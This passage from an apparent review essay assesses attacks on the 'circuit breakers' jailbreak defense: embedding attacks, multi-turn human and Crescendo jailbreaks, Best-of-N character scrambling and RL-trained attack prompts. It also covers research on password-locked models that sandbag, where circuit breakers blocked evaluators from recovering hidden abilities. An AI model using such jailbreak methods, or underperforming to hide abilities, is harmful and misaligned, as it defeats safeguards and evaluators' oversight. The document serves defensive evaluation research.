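In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to Zou and colleagues' version of the input-embedding attack, which optimizes vectors instead of words. The attack success rate against models with RR rose from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral. The defense was the same in both tests, so the original attack had been too weak to measure its robustness.

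Replacing 9.6% with 100% in the original table would raise RR's average on Llama-3 from 3.8% to about 12.9%, more than three times the published figure but still well below the undefended model's 38.1%.

The new result doesn't show how much RR helped against this attack, because Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success on three models without RR (Llama-3 was not one of them). They also call this threat model unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send text but not vectors.

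### Attacks spread over a conversation

Zou and colleagues had made their main claim only for single-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that continue over several turns. They employed experienced red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, and gave them only a chat interface. Up to three red-teamers attempted each of 240 HarmBench requests. Each had 30 minutes per request and did not know about the others' attempts. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the model's response harmful.

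The human red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the RR model and 70.4% against Cygnet. Six automated attacks combined succeeded on only 8.3% of requests against the RR model, counting a request if any of the six worked. The 51.7% figure is probably conservative, because GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the RR jailbreaks that the reviewers had accepted. Without that last filter, it would be about 58%.

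RR still did better than the other defenses in the study. The red-teamers broke Llama-3 on 75.4% of requests when it had latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, and on 87.9% when it was trained to start refusing partway through a harmful reply. But Li and colleagues didn't test Llama-3 without a defense, so the study doesn't show how much RR reduced the attacks' success rate.

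Gray Swan provided access to Cygnet, so that result is harder to dismiss by questioning which model was tested. On the company's chat site, the conversation ended when the circuit breaker triggered, while programmers using the API could continue. The 70.4% figure counts only jailbreaks that came before the circuit breaker triggered, and including later ones raises it to 77.5%. Cygnet had looked much stronger than the RR model under automated attack, but people found it easier to break.

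Some red-teamers described the RR model as reacting to particular words. One reported that it could start producing gibberish even when answering a general question about what doctors do, once the reply mentioned disease. This fits Thompson's explanation of the extra refusals. The gibberish also slowed the attackers, because after one burst they had to restart the conversation or return to an earlier point. Even so, a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

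Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of attack in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless questions and uses the target's answers to move gradually toward the harmful request. A language model played the attacker, with up to ten turns per conversation. They tested ten harmful requests, with 20 runs planned for each. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of conversations with the RR model and 64.2% with ordinary Llama-3.

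RR lowered the rate on nine of the ten requests, but two of them account for nearly two thirds of the total difference. On one request the rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, and on the one where RR didn't help, it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Many of these percentages are impossible with 20 runs, where each success adds five points, so the team must have left some runs out. They also found that the model scoring the conversations didn't always apply their definition of success. RR probably gives some protection here, but ten points is a rough estimate of how much.

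### Why RR misses these attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations they conducted by hand. They trained a small classifier on the RR model's layer-20 representations to distinguish text in the circuit-breaker set from text in the retain set. It was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples it hadn't seen. They used it to label every token of the final harmful reply, changing only the text before it.

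The classifier labeled many more of the reply's tokens harmful when the reply followed a blunt harmful request than when it followed the full conversation. Adding earlier turns generally lowered the harmful share, often sharply with the first added exchange. In these conversations, the representation of a harmful reply with identical wording depended on the turns before it, whereas Zou and colleagues had argued that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that produced it.

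Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness, such as the style of the training text. Five conversations is also a small sample. But the finding explains why an RR model can write a harmful answer without triggering its circuit breaker, since training changed only the representations that resembled its examples.

They also put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message. The classifier gave almost the same results, and the attack generally still worked. This jailbreak is inconvenient because the attacker has to write the model's side of the conversation, but the result suggests that the harmless context matters more than the number of turns. That makes it harder to defend the original claim by limiting it to single-turn attacks.

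### Attackers who keep trying

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used an attack that requires very little skill. A program repeatedly sends the same request with random changes to its characters, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until the model complies. The researchers tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests and read every reply an automatic judge flagged.

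The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against the RR model and 94% against an undefended Llama of the same size. This is one of the better measurements of RR's benefit, because it includes an undefended model and neither success rate is at 100%. The attack reached 67% on Cygnet after the team adjusted the system prompt.

The same study offers a way to measure the attacker's effort. Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate after N attempts with

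−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

A defense that only increases a multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by the same factor at every success rate. With b = 0.3, for example, doubling a means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. A defense that also lowers b does better, because the factor then grows as the attacker aims for a higher success rate.

Hughes wrote in a later comment that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit" compared with Llama-3, and called this some evidence that it does more than raise the starting difficulty. Adversarial training against another attack had left the exponent unchanged. The evidence is tentative, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates don't follow a clean power law. If so, the fitted exponent would depend partly on how many attempts the fit includes.

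Another result suggests that RR works differently from ordinary refusal training. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one needed. The rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 between the RR model and the others. If RR had made every request harder by the same factor, the order would have stayed the same.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, achieved a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, updating its weights based on the score each prompt received. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the result. Unlike the embedding attack, this one produces ordinary text prompts.

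They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, rather than how much work it would take. The 100% result is therefore strong evidence against relying on RR alone to stop a determined attacker. We can infer little from it about whether RR would stop someone with an hour and a small budget.

### Why these rates don't share a scale

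The table gives each team's ASR in percent. A dash means that there is no undefended figure to compare.

| Test | What the attacker controls | Effort allowed | RR | Without RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and Geisler | Input vectors | Optimization using the weights | 100 | 100, on three other models |
| Li and colleagues | Chat messages | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 51.7 | – |
| Hughes and colleagues | One message at a time | 10,000 attempts per request | 52 | 94 |
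| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Chat messages | Up to ten turns per conversation | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Text prompts | Large computing budget | 100 | – |

Three of the RR figures are close to 50%, but they measure different things. Li and colleagues counted requests for which at least one person broke the defense, while Bullwinkel and colleagues counted individual conversations. If an attacker ran three independent conversations for each of Bullwinkel and colleagues' ten requests, at the success rate measured for that request, at least one conversation would succeed on about 78% of the requests on average. Their 54.2% is therefore worse for RR than it looks beside the 51.7%, although the ten requests may also have been easier.

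The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages on three models without RR. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when the paper counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many replies had simply translated the request back into English. An RR model's gibberish would also count as a success under the first method, since it contains no refusal.

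Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, and the attack that had been 32 points ahead ended up 50 points behind. So the ranking of attacks can depend on the attempt budget, and comparing RR with another defense requires using the same attack, budget, requests and judge for both.

### RR as a lock on hidden abilities

RR has held up better in research on sandbagging, a setting it wasn't designed for. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. To create practice cases, some researchers train a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the hidden ability without the password.

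Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, unlock password-locked models by editing their activations. They find a direction that separates the locked and unlocked states, then set the activation along it to its unlocked value. On eleven ordinary password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the accuracy lost to the lock.

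When Le and colleagues added RR to such a lock, the same method recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than before the edit. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. A single set of input vectors, trained to work on every question, recovered at most 2%. They explain that RR disrupts the representations again in later layers each time the model runs, so a fixed edit at an earlier layer doesn't last.

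With the password, the model scored within four points of its original accuracy, so the ability was still there. Removing the RR adapter restored the ordinary lock. On a circuit-broken model released by another team, the edit recovered 35% of the gap when they counted only coherent answers. They also note that embedding attacks optimized separately for each input break circuit breakers. RR therefore seems to resist a single edit applied to every input much better than an attack optimized for one request. In this setting, that robustness makes it harder for safety evaluators to uncover a model's hidden abilities.

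### How Zou and colleagues responded

Zou and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to Confirm Labs. None of them joined the LessWrong discussion in which Thompson answered readers' objections. The version of their paper published at NeurIPS in December 2024 keeps the original figures for the embedding attack and for refusals on WildChat, and it cites neither Confirm Labs nor Schwinn and Geisler.

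The defense's authors also helped their critics. Schwinn and Geisler thank them for their help, and Li and colleagues thank three of them, Zou, Phan and Hendrycks, for assistance and feedback. Gray Swan gave Li and colleagues permission to attack Cygnet, and Li's team shared its results with the defense's authors before publishing.

Gray Swan's description of the method changed little. Its undated research list, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, still presents circuit breaking as protection against strong attacks that the model hasn't seen. That fairly summarizes the 2024 experiments but omits that later attacks reached a 100% success rate.

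### Adaptive attacks as the standard

Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers along with eleven other defenses, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They argue that developers had been testing against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or against general-purpose attacks that used little compute, while a real attacker can study the defense first and design an attack around it. In their view, evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defense, and even if they fail, that doesn't prove the defense is robust.

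Their explanation fits some of the twelve defenses better than it fits RR. They group circuit breakers with defenses trained on existing attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't carry over to new attacks. But Zou and colleagues trained RR on harmful requests and replies, without jailbreaks, to avoid this problem. The more likely weakness is that a new context can move a harmful reply outside the region the training covered, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

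One difficulty with the standard is that if a large enough budget gives 100% attack success against almost every defense, the test no longer shows which defenses take more work to break. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense secure if it can be broken with a day of work on a GPU cluster, which is reasonable for weapons instructions that an attacker needs only once. For a company trying to reduce everyday misuse, a defense that turns a minute's work into a day's could still be worth having. Reporting attack success at several budgets, as Hughes and colleagues did, would let readers judge a defense for either situation.

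Later researchers have drawn on the attacks on RR when evaluating similar defenses. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines another defense based on internal representations, cites Schwinn and Geisler's result among those that "define the bar" for evaluating new defenses. *Reactivating Alignment*, a defense paper from October 2026, cites both the circuit-breaker paper and the Confirm Labs post.

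Attacks that adapt to the model are also the most effective kind against much newer systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Under two automated attacks, one that searches many revised prompts and one that rewrites the request persuasively, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as ciphers worked less than 0.2% of the time on the two models they were tested on.

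Fable 5.1's higher rate may be partly due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against it. All three figures probably also understate what a determined attacker could do, because the prompt search was a general-purpose method with a modest budget. Nasr and colleagues consider that kind of test too weak.
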